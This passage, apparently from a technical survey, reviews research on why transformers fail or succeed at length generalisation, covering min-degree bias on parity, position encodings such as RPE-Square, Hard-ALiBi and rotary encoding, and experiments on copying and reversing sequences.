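| +1 | +1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

The value −3 is possible because the networks in this work output a single real number. Taking only its sign would give −1, which is still wrong.

Abbe and colleagues prove that three simple kinds of network tend towards the min-degree interpolator. One is the random features model, which has a fixed, random hidden layer and trains only the output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the function that fits the training data with the smallest output weights. With d inputs, representing a product of k variables takes weights whose squares sum to at least the order of dᵏ, so low-degree products take much smaller weights. This proof applies to functions that depend on a fixed number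 of inputs while the total number of inputs grows. The other two proofs cover networks that compute only linear functions.

For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers ten times on each of three functions of 15 bits, one of which was the two-bit parity above with 13 irrelevant bits added. In all three cases, the average learned function was very close to the min-degree interpolator, and the weight on the product x₁x₂ was close to zero.

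### Parity with a limit on the number of −1s

The two-bit example extends to longer parities. Suppose the task is the parity of k bits, and the training inputs contain at most r values of −1, where r is less than k. This limit acts as a training length, because the +1s don't affect the answer. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one function of degree at most r fits all these inputs, and that this function, the min-degree interpolator, has a mean squared test error larger than the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For 15 bits and r = 6, this bound is 3,003², or about nine million, whereas a model that always output 0 would have an error of 1.

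The source of such large errors is easiest to see when no training input contains more than one −1. The min-degree interpolator is then 1 − 2m, where m is the number of −1s. As m goes from 0 to 4, the correct answers are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, but this function gives 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. It matches parity at the two trained values, but it is linear in m, so it keeps falling. If only the sign counts, it answers −1 for every m above zero, which is right when m is odd and wrong when m is even. Averaged over many lengths, its accuracy would be close to chance. Anil and colleagues saw accuracy at that level when they tested language models on numbers of ones outside the trained range, although their models may have failed for other reasons.

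Abbe and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on the parity of 15 bits. They trained networks on inputs with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 values of −1, and one on all inputs. Networks trained with lower limits gave less weight to the correct 15-bit product and more to low-degree products. These networks were multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, so the result is only indirect evidence about transformers. In the same paper, multilayer perceptrons also followed the min-degree rule less closely than encoder-only transformers, often learning a mixture of the correct function and the substitute.

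The preference for low degree can help if longer inputs come later in training. In an experiment on the parity of 30 bits, training began with inputs containing at most one −1, and the limit rose by one whenever the error became small enough. The network learned the full parity with this schedule, but did not learn it without the schedule, even from 100,000 examples.

### A transformer that used the constant bits

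Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found a transformer that contradicts the min-degree account, which predicts that a model will ignore any input that never changes in training. The task was AND, where the correct output is 1 if all 20 input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In training, the last five bits were always 1, the neutral value for AND. Half of the training inputs were all ones, and the rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. In the test, the 0 appeared among the last five bits instead.

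The min-degree interpolator does not depend on those five bits, so it would output 1 every time and score 50%. The decoder-only transformer scored 100%. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues note that one attention layer can check the whole input for a 0. Excluding five positions would make the computation more complicated without improving the fit. They argue that simplicity should be measured by what a transformer can easily compute, and they support this by reporting that multilayer perceptrons did not generalise this way. A later section discusses the idea as the RASP-L conjecture.

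The test is narrow, with only 16 different training inputs and six different test inputs, none of which contained more than one 0. Still, the task closely resembles a padded one, with a training length of 15 and a maximum length of 20, and the model did generalise. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not think this result contradicts the earlier work, since neither side claims that its account applies everywhere.

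Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because the answer depends on all the input bits. To show the effect of irrelevant bits, they trained a transformer on the parity of four bits with one bit fixed at +1. The model almost recovered the correct four-bit product when the input contained only those bits. When they added a few irrelevant random bits, the weight on that product fell quickly, and the model instead learned the product of the three parity bits that varied.

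Padded copying looks more like this second situation than like AND, because the fourth symbol of the answer depends on only one input position. However, the reply is based on experiments with parity rather than AND, and with encoder-only rather than decoder-only models, and that difference in architecture matters.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of two target bits among 16, with one of the two fixed at +1 in training. When they restricted attention to earlier positions, as in a decoder-only model, and removed the position encoding, the result came to depend on where the target bits were. The model put 55% of the weight on the correct product when the target bits were the first two and the first was fixed, and 47% when they were the last two and the last was fixed. In the other six arrangements, the correct product received 15% or less. Restoring the position encoding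 reduced the highest figure to 17%.

### Digits are not bits

The min-degree account was developed for inputs with two possible values, whereas a digit has ten. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, tested inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1. They trained a transformer to multiply x₁ by x₂, with at least one of the two always equal to 1. The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits such data, as it does for bits. At the learning rate where training settled down, the model instead learned something very close to

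½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On these inputs, the expression always equals the smaller of the two numbers. That is correct whenever one of them is 1. Of the four unseen combinations, it is correct only for 0 × 0. The model avoided the min-degree interpolator, but it still did not learn multiplication.

Therefore, even if the min-degree account does not hold, the model may fail on longer inputs, because it may have found a different shortcut.

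The theory is also incomplete for transformers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) notes that support for the min-degree hypothesis came from experiments and much simpler architectures. It proves that transformers can generalise well on functions made of a few low-degree products, but the proof assumes an idealised training method that finds solutions whose error barely changes when the parameters change slightly.

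*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) examines sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters always has some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, since every flip changes it. The paper reports that the preference for low sensitivity persists after training. These results give a reason for the difficulty of parity that does not depend on its degree.

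### Why no method works for every task

Chen and colleagues explain the problem without relying on any one measure of simplicity. They build on the previous section's distinction between the size of a problem and the length of its string. In their description, an instance starts as a list with one item per place, so longer problems have more items. For 57 + 948, the list is (7, 8), (5, 4), (0, 9), starting from the units. A rule determines the answer from this list, and a data format turns the list into a string.

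Each additional item adds a dimension to the problem, and short examples do not vary in that dimension. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this situation, any two functions that fit the training data have the same average error across all possible targets that also fit it. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

In the three-bit example, sixteen targets fit the training data. For any unseen input, eight of them give +1 and eight give −1, so any prediction is right for half of them. The training data give no reason to prefer the parity of all three bits to the parity of the first two, so any preference must come from something else.

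Length generalisation is still possible in practice. Most of the 16 targets are of no interest, and real tasks have regularities, such as the rule that every digit place in a sum works the same way. The theorem rules out learning that regularity from short examples without a prior preference for it. The theorem no longer applies once a few long examples are added to training, a technique called priming.

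### Absolute and relative positions in a simplified model

A position encoding can provide this kind of preference. To show how, Chen and colleagues analyse a much simplified attention layer. Its inputs are ±1 values padded with +1, and the layer is given n, the last place that holds a −1. Its output is

A(1, n)x₁ + A(2, n)x₂ + … + A(n, n)xₙ,

where the weight A(i, n) depends only on the positions i and n, not on the symbols there. The layer thus attends from the last place in use to all the places up to it.

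With absolute positions, each position i has its own learned vector p(i), and A(i, n) is the dot product of p(i) and p(n). If no training input is longer than five positions, training never changes p(6) or any later vector. Chen and colleagues prove that as the starting values of these vectors approach zero, so do all the weights for longer inputs. The layer then outputs zero for every input longer than five, whatever the correct answer is.

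With relative positions, A(i, n) is a learned number b(n − i), which depends only on the distance. If the task is to add the last two values in use, b(0) and b(1) must equal 1 and all the other numbers must equal 0. Inputs of up to five places are enough to learn these numbers, which then also work for 20 places.

Now suppose the task is to add all the values in use. A layer trained on inputs of up to five places learns b(0) to b(4), but the numbers for greater distances stay at their initial zero. Given a 20-place input, it adds only the last five values. In both cases, by the theorem for relative positions, the layer generalises if and only if the correct function puts no weight on distances absent from training.

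Sabbaghi and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. In their task, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs at the same place and neighbouring places. During training, all places after a certain point contain zeros. With absolute positions, training shrinks the vectors for those places almost to zero, and the model fails when real values appear there. With relative positions, the model generalises.

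These results help explain why padding can work well with relative positions. In the padded, reversed sums of the previous section, matching digits are always N and 2N + 1 positions back, so even one-digit sums contain the distances needed to find the matching digits in a 20-digit sum. Neither proof covers a full transformer, which has several layers and in which attention also depends on the symbols.

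### Measuring positions from markers

Relative positions are less useful when the format makes the distance to the required token depend on the string's length. When a model copies a c d b without padding, the start marker is at position 1, the letters are at positions 2 to 5 and the equals sign is at position 6. After writing a and c, the model is at position 8 and needs the d at position 4, which is four positions back. For a string of n letters, the required letter is always n positions back, so a model trained on up to five letters has never had to copy from six positions back.

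RPE-Square, introduced in the previous section, replaces this distance with a difference between two distances. In the example, position 8 is two places after the equals sign, and the d is three places after the start marker. The difference is 2 − 3 = −1, which is the same for every letter and string length.

The encoding uses (j − l) − (i − k) for a query at position j and a key at position i, where l and k are the positions of two markers. The model treats every earlier position as a candidate marker and averages over these positions, using weights from its attention scores, so it can learn to rely on the start marker and the equals sign without the designer specifying them.

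To test this on copying, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 2,000 strings of each length from 1 to 5 and tested it on lengths up to 10. After 1,000 training steps, the model with RPE-Square copied the longer strings almost perfectly, while the model with ordinary relative positions showed almost no length generalisation. The same difference appeared in the previous section's test on unpadded addition.

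The researchers then compared six encodings on these two tasks and three others: parity with intermediate results, multiplication by a single digit and division by a single digit. RPE-Square did best overall, and Abacus, a form of position coupling, was the only other encoding that generalised well. Rotary encoding, ALiBi, ordinary relative positions and no encoding did poorly. The test inputs were at most twice as long as the training inputs, so the results are weak evidence about performance on much longer inputs.

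RPE-Square does not suit every task either. The last digit of a sum depends only on the units digits of the two numbers. For the task of finding that digit, Chen and colleagues designed another encoding, which uses each token's distance from a marker directly. It generalised to longer numbers, while ordinary relative positions did not. In both cases the researchers worked out which positions the answer depended on, then chose an encoding that made them easy to find.

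### Adding the missing assumption

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (*Making Transformers Logical*, 2026) tested whether built-in structure can change the function a transformer learns from the same data. They added a learnable mask to the attention scores, initialised to favour attention between the inputs that had to be combined. On two-bit parity with one combination left out of training, an ordinary transformer got 100% of the seen inputs right and 0% of the unseen ones, while one with the mask got 100% of both, on average over five runs. On the majority vote of three bits, the mask raised accuracy on unseen inputs from 60% to 100%.

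How the structure was added also mattered. When the researchers initialised the query and key parameters to produce the same attention pattern, training largely erased it, and accuracy on unseen parity inputs stayed at 0%. The mask reduced the error on unseen inputs by only about two thirds on one of the four Boolean tasks, and it required the researchers to know in advance which inputs belonged together.

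A change to the training objective can have a similar effect. One of the 15-bit functions that Abbe and colleagues studied treats all its input bits alike, but its min-degree interpolator does not. The transformer learned the interpolator and had a mean squared error of 8.14. When the researchers penalised the model for changing its output when the input bits were rearranged, the error fell to 0.95.

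Longer training examples can also exclude wrong functions, because inputs that keep getting longer eventually contradict each simple but incorrect rule. However, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out that this may require impractically long inputs, even for a method that always finds the simplest rule that fits the training data.

Padding to N places defines the target function for every input up to that length, but other functions fit short padded examples equally well. Whether a model learns the target function depends on the architecture, the position encoding and the training method.

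## Copying a sequence

Copying needs no calculation, because every symbol of the answer is already in the input and the model only has to find the right one at each step. A decoder-only model can do this by content or by position. To copy by content, it looks in the input for the symbol it has just written and writes the symbol that follows it there. To copy by position, it writes the nth symbol of the input as the nth symbol of the copy.

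Suppose the input is `a c d b` and the model has written `a c` so far. It can choose the next letter by content, finding the `c` in the input and copying the letter after it, or by position, copying the third letter. Both methods give `d` here, but they fail on different inputs.

### Copying by position

The previous section showed that when a model copies an unpadded string of n letters, the letter it needs is always n positions back. Looking back the same distance also lets the model stop at the right point, because after it copies the last letter, the separator between the input and the copy is n positions back.

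The model first has to determine n, however, because looking back five positions works only for five-letter strings. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that rotary encoding represents retrieval from a fixed distance more readily than retrieval from a distance that depends on the input's length.

Padding the input to N places removes this dependence. If the start marker is at position 1, the letters begin at position 2 and the separator is always at position N + 2. After writing k letters, the model is at position N + 2 + k. The next letter to copy is letter k + 1 of the input, at position k + 2, which is (N + 2 + k) − (k + 2) = N positions back, whatever the value of n. With N = 20, the distance is 20 for both a three-letter string and a 20-letter string. After the last real letter, the same rule copies the pad tokens and then reaches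 the separator.

Training on short padded strings therefore teaches the model the copying distance that long strings need. It doesn't force the model to copy from that distance at every position, since a model that always outputs padding at the later positions fits the same data.

### Copying by content

Two attention layers are enough to copy by content. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and stores that position's symbol. In the example, the position of d holds both d and the preceding c. In the second layer, the position where the model has just written c attends to the position that stores c as its preceding symbol, and retrieves d. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head. It relies only on a distance of one position, which even very short strings contain, so it can work at any length.

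Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote this method as a short program. They put the same start marker before both the input and the copy, and an end marker after the input. Matching the start marker leads the program to the first letter, and matching the last letter leads it to the end marker, so it needs no separate rules for starting and stopping.

The method fails when a symbol repeats. In the string a b a c, one a comes before b and the other before c. After writing an a, a model that matches only that symbol cannot choose between b and c. Repeats are common even in short strings. A random string of ten letters from a 26-letter alphabet has about a 14% chance of containing no repeats, and a string of three or more symbols from a two-symbol alphabet always contains one.

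Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained six-layer decoder-only transformers with learned absolute positions to copy strings with and without repeated symbols. The strings without repeats used an alphabet of 100 symbols. After training on such strings of up to 40 symbols, the models had a median accuracy of 100% over 20 runs on strings of 50. When the alphabet had only two symbols, so that symbols repeated, the models did not generalise to longer strings.

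Untrained position vectors do not explain the difference, because training reached all the vectors in both tasks. The researchers filled each 512-token context with several strings and shifted the starting point at random. They argue that copying two-symbol strings requires exact arithmetic on positions, which is hard for a transformer to learn. This idea is part of the RASP-L conjecture, covered in a later section. The successful test used strings only 25% longer than those in training, and strings without repeats cannot exceed 100 symbols because the alphabet has only 100.

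### Matching several symbols at once

A model can avoid most ambiguity by matching the last several symbols instead of one. In a b a c, the pair b a occurs only once, so after writing a b a the model can identify c as the next symbol. The number of symbols it needs to match depends on the length of the string and the size of the alphabet. A random string of 1,000 letters has about 500,000 pairs of starting points, and the probability that a given pair begins the same five-letter sequence is 1 in 26⁵, or about 1 in 12 million, so about 4% of such strings contain a repeated five-letter sequence. For repeats to be similarly rare in strings of 1,000 binary symbols, the sequences must be about 24 symbols long.

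*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy in this way. If it matches sequences of n symbols from an alphabet of D, it can copy strings of up to Dⁿ symbols, with an error rate below the probability that the string contains a repeated n-symbol sequence. The width it needs grows only in proportion to n, so a small increase in width allows much longer strings.

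Their proof uses a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi. An attention layer usually contains several heads, which compute attention separately. In Hard-ALiBi, some heads can each attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, including the current one. The other heads can attend to all earlier tokens and receive no position information. A head that gives equal weight to the last three tokens outputs their average, and multiplying this by 3 gives their sum. Subtracting the sum of the last two tokens, obtained the same way from another head, leaves the third-last token. Each position can therefore store the symbols before it in order, and a head with unlimited range can search earlier positions for a match.

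Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. They counted a copy as correct only if it matched the original exactly. With Hard-ALiBi, accuracy was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. With ALiBi or no position encoding, it declined gradually, and with rotary encoding it was much lower on long strings. The spread they report is between batches of test strings, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

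To find out how the Hard-ALiBi model copied, the researchers inserted a second copy of a short sequence into each test string, usually with a different symbol after it. Accuracy changed little when the duplicates had up to four symbols, but began to fall when they had five or more. On ordinary random strings, the model's accuracy also matched an ideal program's that looks up the last five symbols. These results agree with the design of the best version, in which six of the 16 heads had windows of one to six tokens. In the proof's construction, those windows are just enough for each position to store the five symbols before it. The model's success at 1,000 letters therefore depended on random strings rarely repeating long sequences.

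The paper also compared transformers with state space models, which read the input from left to right and keep a memory of fixed size. If the memory can be in S different states, the model can produce at most S different copies, so it must fail on nearly all strings when there are far more than S possible strings. In the experiment, accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters for Mamba, a recent state space model, and for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. Limited memory cannot fully explain this drop, because 50 random letters take only about 235 bits to store, and the paper's own example of a memory, 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, holds 32,000 bits. The models had probably learned a way of storing strings that worked only at the trained lengths.

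Reliable copying also helps transformers run other algorithms. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses Hard-ALiBi in a transformer that writes each step of an algorithm in a scratchpad, as a copy of the previous step with small changes.

### Long repetitions and knowing when to stop

A model cannot copy a string such as a a a a a a by matching symbols, even if it matches many at once, because every part of the string looks the same. The next letter is easy to predict, but the model has to count to know when to stop. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading language models copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few letters when the text contained long runs of one letter.

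They also prove that some transformers, however wide, must fail on such runs. The proof covers models without position encoding, Hard-ALiBi with short windows, and a version of ALiBi that computes its penalties by repeated addition. The length of a long run affects these models' predictions only through the sums that attention computes, and computers round those sums. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000. Once a run is long enough, another identical letter leaves the model's prediction unchanged. So if the model correctly writes the last letter of the run, it will keep writing that letter.

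The theorem assumes that the computer adds terms from left to right, rounding after each addition, and that depth and numerical precision do not grow too quickly with the maximum string length. With exact sums, a model could still detect the length of the run. The theorem does not cover rotary encoding, sine-wave positions or ordinary ALiBi, but in experiments these also failed on long runs of one letter, even within the training lengths.

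Guo and colleagues solve the problem with a model that can encode each input letter's distance from the start marker and each copied letter's distance from the marker that begins the copy. The twelfth letter of the input and the twelfth letter of the copy then have the same number, however long the string is. RPE-Square, described in the previous section, also compares distances from two markers.

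The model represents each distance by its remainders after division by several small primes. With 5, 7, 11 and 13, the number 12 becomes 2, 5, 1 and 12. These sets of remainders repeat every 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 numbers, so 5,017 has the same remainders as 12. The trained models copied strings much longer than those in training, with nearly perfect accuracy up to about 5,005 symbols. Just beyond that length, accuracy fell sharply on random and moderately repetitive strings. Copying by matching content should not fail specifically at that length, so this is good evidence that the models copied by position.

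Wen and colleagues reach a similar solution by treating text as a grid. In their encoding, 2D-RoPE, each line break starts a new row, and every token has a row number and a column number. If the input is on one line and the copy on the next, matching letters are always the same number of columns apart. This gives the fixed distance that padding provides, without filler. Trained on binary strings, one-layer models copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer models at up to 100 times. The basic method needs a line break between input and output, but they also built a version that learns the row and column numbers and generalised without the line break.

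The same paper gives further evidence that pretrained language models copy largely by content. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols to make strings of 1,000 symbols, then changed some symbols at random. All three language models tested on these strings made more mistakes when more of the blocks remained identical. In other tests, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on a substantial share of repetitive strings that fitted easily in their contexts.

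### Random positions

Another way to prepare a model for longer strings is to vary the position numbers during training, as Shimizu and colleagues do with random float sampling. For a training sequence of n tokens, they draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them and multiply them by 1,000. In testing, they space the numbers evenly over the same range, so tokens are 25 units apart in a 40-token sequence and 12.5 units apart in an 80-token sequence. The model has already trained on gaps of both sizes because random draws produce many different gaps, and the positions in a longer sequence stay within the trained range.

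The researchers trained 12-layer decoder-only models to copy up to 20 words and tested them on up to 40. With random float sampling applied to sine-wave positions, exact-match accuracy was about 80% at 40 words. Without position encoding, accuracy had already fallen to about 20% at 30 words. Models with ordinary sine-wave or rotary positions showed almost no length generalisation.

The method depends on similarly distributed position numbers in training and testing. With rotary encoding, average accuracy on the longer strings was 83.7%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers drew the training positions from a bell-shaped distribution but kept the test positions evenly spaced, and recovered to 81.9% when the test positions followed the same distribution. The size of the position range hardly mattered, with accuracy of 83.4% for a range of 10 and 83.6% for a range of 100,000.

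One published error looks like a failure of matching. The input contained J B J F, and the model wrote J F J F, following the first J with the letter that comes after the second. It copied the other 20 tokens correctly, but the answer scored zero under exact match. A single example cannot show how common such errors were. In the researchers' error analysis, the rotary model with random float sampling made no errors on a separate task, copying one word repeated many times. The difficulty there is stopping after the right number of words, but the runs had at most a few dozen words, so they were a much easier test than the long runs in Guo and colleagues' work.

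### Keeping the distance fixed

In ordinary copying, longer strings bring both new positions and new distances between each output symbol and its source. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) uses a shift task, where the output at each position is the input symbol three places earlier. The distance is therefore always 3, just as it is always N in padded copying. Unlike padded strings, however, long strings in the shift task still occupy positions beyond those in training.

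Two-layer transformers were trained on lengths of 8 to 16 and tested on lengths of up to 48. With rotary encoding, per-token accuracy stayed at 100%. With learned absolute positions, it fell to 66% at length 24, 51% at length 32 and 37% at length 48. These lower scores closely follow the share of positions seen in training. At length 48, the first 16 positions make up 33% of the string, and correct guesses at later positions can account for the rest. The model with learned absolute positions had learned the shift separately for each position, and its exact-match accuracy at length 48 would have been close to zero.

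Rotary encoding succeeds here because position affects its attention scores only through distance. If a model gives the highest score to the symbol three places back at length 16, it will do the same at length 48 unless a greater distance gets a higher score. The weight on the correct symbol still shrinks as attention is spread over more symbols. In a simpler test, a one-layer model had to retrieve the second-to-last symbol, and its accuracy fell from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48.

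Not all relative encodings succeeded. In the one-layer tests, ALiBi retrieved the symbol one place back with about 97% accuracy, but the symbol two places back with only 11–13%, where guessing would give 5%. ALiBi always penalises the farther symbol more, so the model attended to the wrong one. Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1, was also essential. When Singh and colleagues removed it from a rotary model, accuracy was 96% at the trained lengths but 7% at length 48.

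### New distances without new positions

By contrast, Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the context at 256 tokens, so testing involved no new positions, and varied only how far back the tokens to be copied were. In their task, ten random tokens come before a marker, other random tokens follow, and after a second marker the model must copy the original ten. If the markers are d positions apart, each token to be copied is d + 10 positions back. Nevermann and Gros trained eight-layer models with d between 15 and 25 and tested them with d up to 120.

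All the models were accurate at the trained delays. Outside that range, the model without position encoding did best, ALiBi came next and rotary encoding did worst. Since there were no unseen positions, the unseen distances must have caused rotary encoding's poor results. Its attention scores are defined at every distance up to 255, but training only required retrieval from 25 to 35 positions back.

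The advantage of having no position encoding depended on model size. Small models without one struggled even at the trained delays and were much less stable than small models with ALiBi or rotary encoding. The scores also overstate how well the models copy, because they come from the best of five runs, although the runs differed little, and because the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, so a mistake could not affect later tokens.

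Nevermann and Gros also varied the range of delays in training. A model trained on delays of 0 to 50 handled longer delays than one trained on 0 to 5, but its reach beyond the trained range grew less than proportionally. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), a theoretical study, suggests why variety matters. In the simplified form of training it analyses, the diversity of distances determines which method a transformer learns. With few distances, looking a fixed number of places back fits the data, while more varied distances favour matching content.

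Without padding, copying each token from a fixed distance back is a shortcut that fails on new lengths, and training on many lengths discourages it. Padding every string to N places makes the distance the same for all of them. Training on many lengths then no longer discourages the shortcut, but the shortcut is correct at every length up to N.

### Why the rankings of encodings differ

These studies seem to disagree about which encoding is best.

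| Study | Distance to the required symbol | Training and longest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | length of the string | 50 → 1,000 letters | Hard-ALiBi best; ALiBi and no encoding well above rotary |
| Shimizu and colleagues | length of the string | 20 → 40 words | random float sampling above no encoding; ordinary rotary near zero |
| Nevermann and Gros | delay plus 10 | delays of 15–25 → 120 | no encoding best; rotary worst |
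| Singh and colleagues | always 3 | 16 → 48 symbols | rotary at 100%; learned absolute at 37% |

Differences in how far back the model must look account for most of the disagreement about rotary encoding. Rotary encoding did well when this distance was the same in every instance and badly when longer instances or delays required a new distance. Both results follow if training teaches a rotary model to look back a particular number of places. Padded copying, like the shift task, keeps the distance constant, so rotary encoding's poor results on unpadded strings are weak evidence against using it on padded ones.

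The choice of symbols also affects the ranking. Random letters or words can usually be identified from the few symbols before them, which favours Hard-ALiBi and models without position encoding. In the shift task, the preceding symbols do not help, because the symbols are random and the answer depends only on position. Singh and colleagues did not test a model without position encoding on this task. Copying long repetitive strings also requires position information, and Guo and colleagues' theorem applies to exactly the encodings that did well on random letters.

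Model size may matter too. A model without position encoding first has to compute positions from the number of tokens it can attend to, which seems to require a fairly large network. The models of Jelassi, Shimizu, and Nevermann and Gros had eight or twelve layers, while those of Singh and colleagues had one or two.

The results without position encoding are harder to explain. Accuracy declined gradually over much longer strings in Jelassi and colleagues' experiment, but fell to about 20% at only 1.5 times the training length in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment. Jelassi and colleagues packed several strings into each 420-token training context, so their models were trained to find the right symbol among hundreds of tokens. A context of that size can hold a string of 200 letters and its copy. Packing may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also differed in vocabulary, training data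 and model width, and neither tested packing on its own.

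## Reversing a sequence

Reversal, like copying, needs no calculation, but the output begins with the last symbol of the string, so the model has to locate where the string ends. If the input is padded, the string may end before the input does, and the position of the padding then affects what the model has to learn. Reversal as a task differs from writing numbers in reversed format, where the experimenter reverses the digits before the model receives them.

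### Where the padding goes

Suppose the string a b c has to fit a width of five places. The table shows three ways to arrange the input and the answer, where n is the number of letters.

| Input | Answer | Where place i of the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a b c □ □ | □ □ c b a | place 6 − i of the input |
| a b c □ □ | c b a □ □ | place n + 1 − i of the input, or padding if i is greater than n |
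| □ □ a b c | c b a □ □ | place 6 − i of the input |

The first arrangement reverses all five places, including any padding. Place 1 of the answer always comes from place 5 of the input, and place 2 from place 4, whether the string has one letter or five.

The second arrangement keeps the answer at the left, which makes it a different function. Place 1 of the answer comes from place 3 of the input for a b c, but from place 5 for a five-letter string. The model has to find the last letter before it can write anything, so the first symbol of the answer depends on all five input places. The third arrangement restores the fixed rule by moving the padding to the left of the input.

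*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) gives a short program for reversal in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond roughly to the layers of a transformer. The program copies the symbol at input position length − index − 1 to each output position, where index is the output position and counting starts from 0. RASP provides the length, but a transformer has to compute it unless padding makes it constant.

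The problem of unused places remains even with a fixed rule. If no training string has more than three letters, a model can write padding in the first two places of every answer (in the first arrangement) or the last two (in the third) without making a mistake during training.

### How far back the model has to look

Most experiments on reversal let the length vary instead of padding to a maximum. Suppose a decoder-only model reverses a c d b, with a start marker at position 1, the letters at positions 2 to 5 and an equals sign at position 6. From position 6 it predicts b, which is one position back. From position 7 it predicts d, which is three positions back at position 4. The c is then five positions back and the a seven.

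For a string of n letters, the model predicts the kth symbol of the answer from position n + 1 + k, and the source of that symbol is at position n + 2 − k. These positions are 2k − 1 apart, whatever the value of n. One step after the last letter, the source position holds the start marker, which the model can use as a signal to stop.

In unpadded copying, by contrast, every symbol of an n-letter string is n positions back. If a model trained on up to 20 letters is given 24, copying by position requires the untrained distance 24 for every letter. Reversal requires untrained distances, from 41 to 47, only for the last four letters, because the first 20 use the odd distances from 1 to 39, which all occurred in training. The longest trained distances are also the rarest. If all lengths from 1 to 20 are equally common, every training string contains the distance 1, but only one in 20 contains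 the distance 39.

A model that has learned these distances one by one would therefore start reversing a long string correctly but fail towards the end. On 40 letters, it would get at least half the letters right but almost never the whole answer. Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their shift task, where per-token accuracy with learned absolute positions followed the share of the string's positions that had been trained.

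To apply the general rule, the model also has to keep track of k, because the distance between each new symbol and its source grows by two at every step. The source is as far before the equals sign as the new symbol will be after it. RPE-Square, the encoding by Chen and colleagues that suits copying, uses the difference between two distances, each measured from a marker. For reversal, that difference changes with every symbol, while the sum of the two distances stays constant.

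The same calculation applies to padded strings, with the width N in place of n. When the model reverses the whole width, even the shortest string uses every odd distance from 1 to 2N − 1. For a b c □ □, the padding is 1 and 3 positions back and the letters are 5, 7 and 9 positions back. If the answer stays at the left, the distance for symbol k is N − n + 2k − 1. With N = 5, the first letter of the answer is therefore three positions back for a three-letter string and one position back for a five-letter string.

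### Reversing by content

A model can avoid these distances by searching the input for the symbol it has just written and writing the symbol before it. This takes two attention layers, like an induction head, but the second layer attends to the matching position itself and retrieves the preceding symbol, which the first layer stored there. As with copying, a repeated symbol makes the match ambiguous.

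*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) examines the attention heads responsible for this in pretrained language models and calls them anti-induction heads. Disabling them severely impaired backward copying and left forward copying intact, while disabling the induction heads had the opposite effect. Pretrained models have fewer and weaker anti-induction heads than induction heads, which the paper says is why they copy worse backwards than forwards. Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads the task required and removed the difference in performance.

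### The Universal Transformer

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of length generalisation on reversal. They trained their model on strings of 40 decimal digits and tested it on strings of 400. The model has an encoder and a decoder, and writes its answer one symbol at a time. It applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers, so the number of steps can vary. In training, they started the position numbers at a random value to encourage the model to rely on relative positions.

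| Model | Copying, per token | Copying, exact match | Reversal, per token | Reversal, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 9% | 66% | 11% |
| Transformer | 53% | 3% | 13% | 6% |
| Universal Transformer | 91% | 35% | 96% | 46% |
| Neural GPU | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with the Neural GPU is uneven, because only that model had a special training schedule.

The ordinary transformer's per-token accuracy was far lower for reversal than for copying, but it reversed twice as many strings without error as it copied. The Universal Transformer's per-token accuracy on reversal was 96%, which would give almost no perfect answers if the errors were independent, since 0.96⁴⁰⁰ is less than one in ten million. It reversed 46% of the strings perfectly, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in the other 54%, where about 7% of the symbols, or around 30 per string, were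 wrong. This pattern can be inferred only by using both scores.

In a separate test with a maximum length of 55, the Universal Transformer copied and reversed every string correctly. The ordinary transformer copied 63% of the strings correctly and reversed 26%, whereas the LSTM did better at reversal (32%) than at copying (11%). An LSTM reads from left to right and has limited memory, and reversal starts with the symbols it has read most recently.

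### Binary strings of up to 500 symbols

In a larger study, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) compared 20,910 models on 15 tasks, grouped by the kind of memory a simple machine needs to solve them. Reversal needs a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item is accessible. The machine adds each symbol to the stack as it reads the string, then removes the symbols one at a time, in reverse order.

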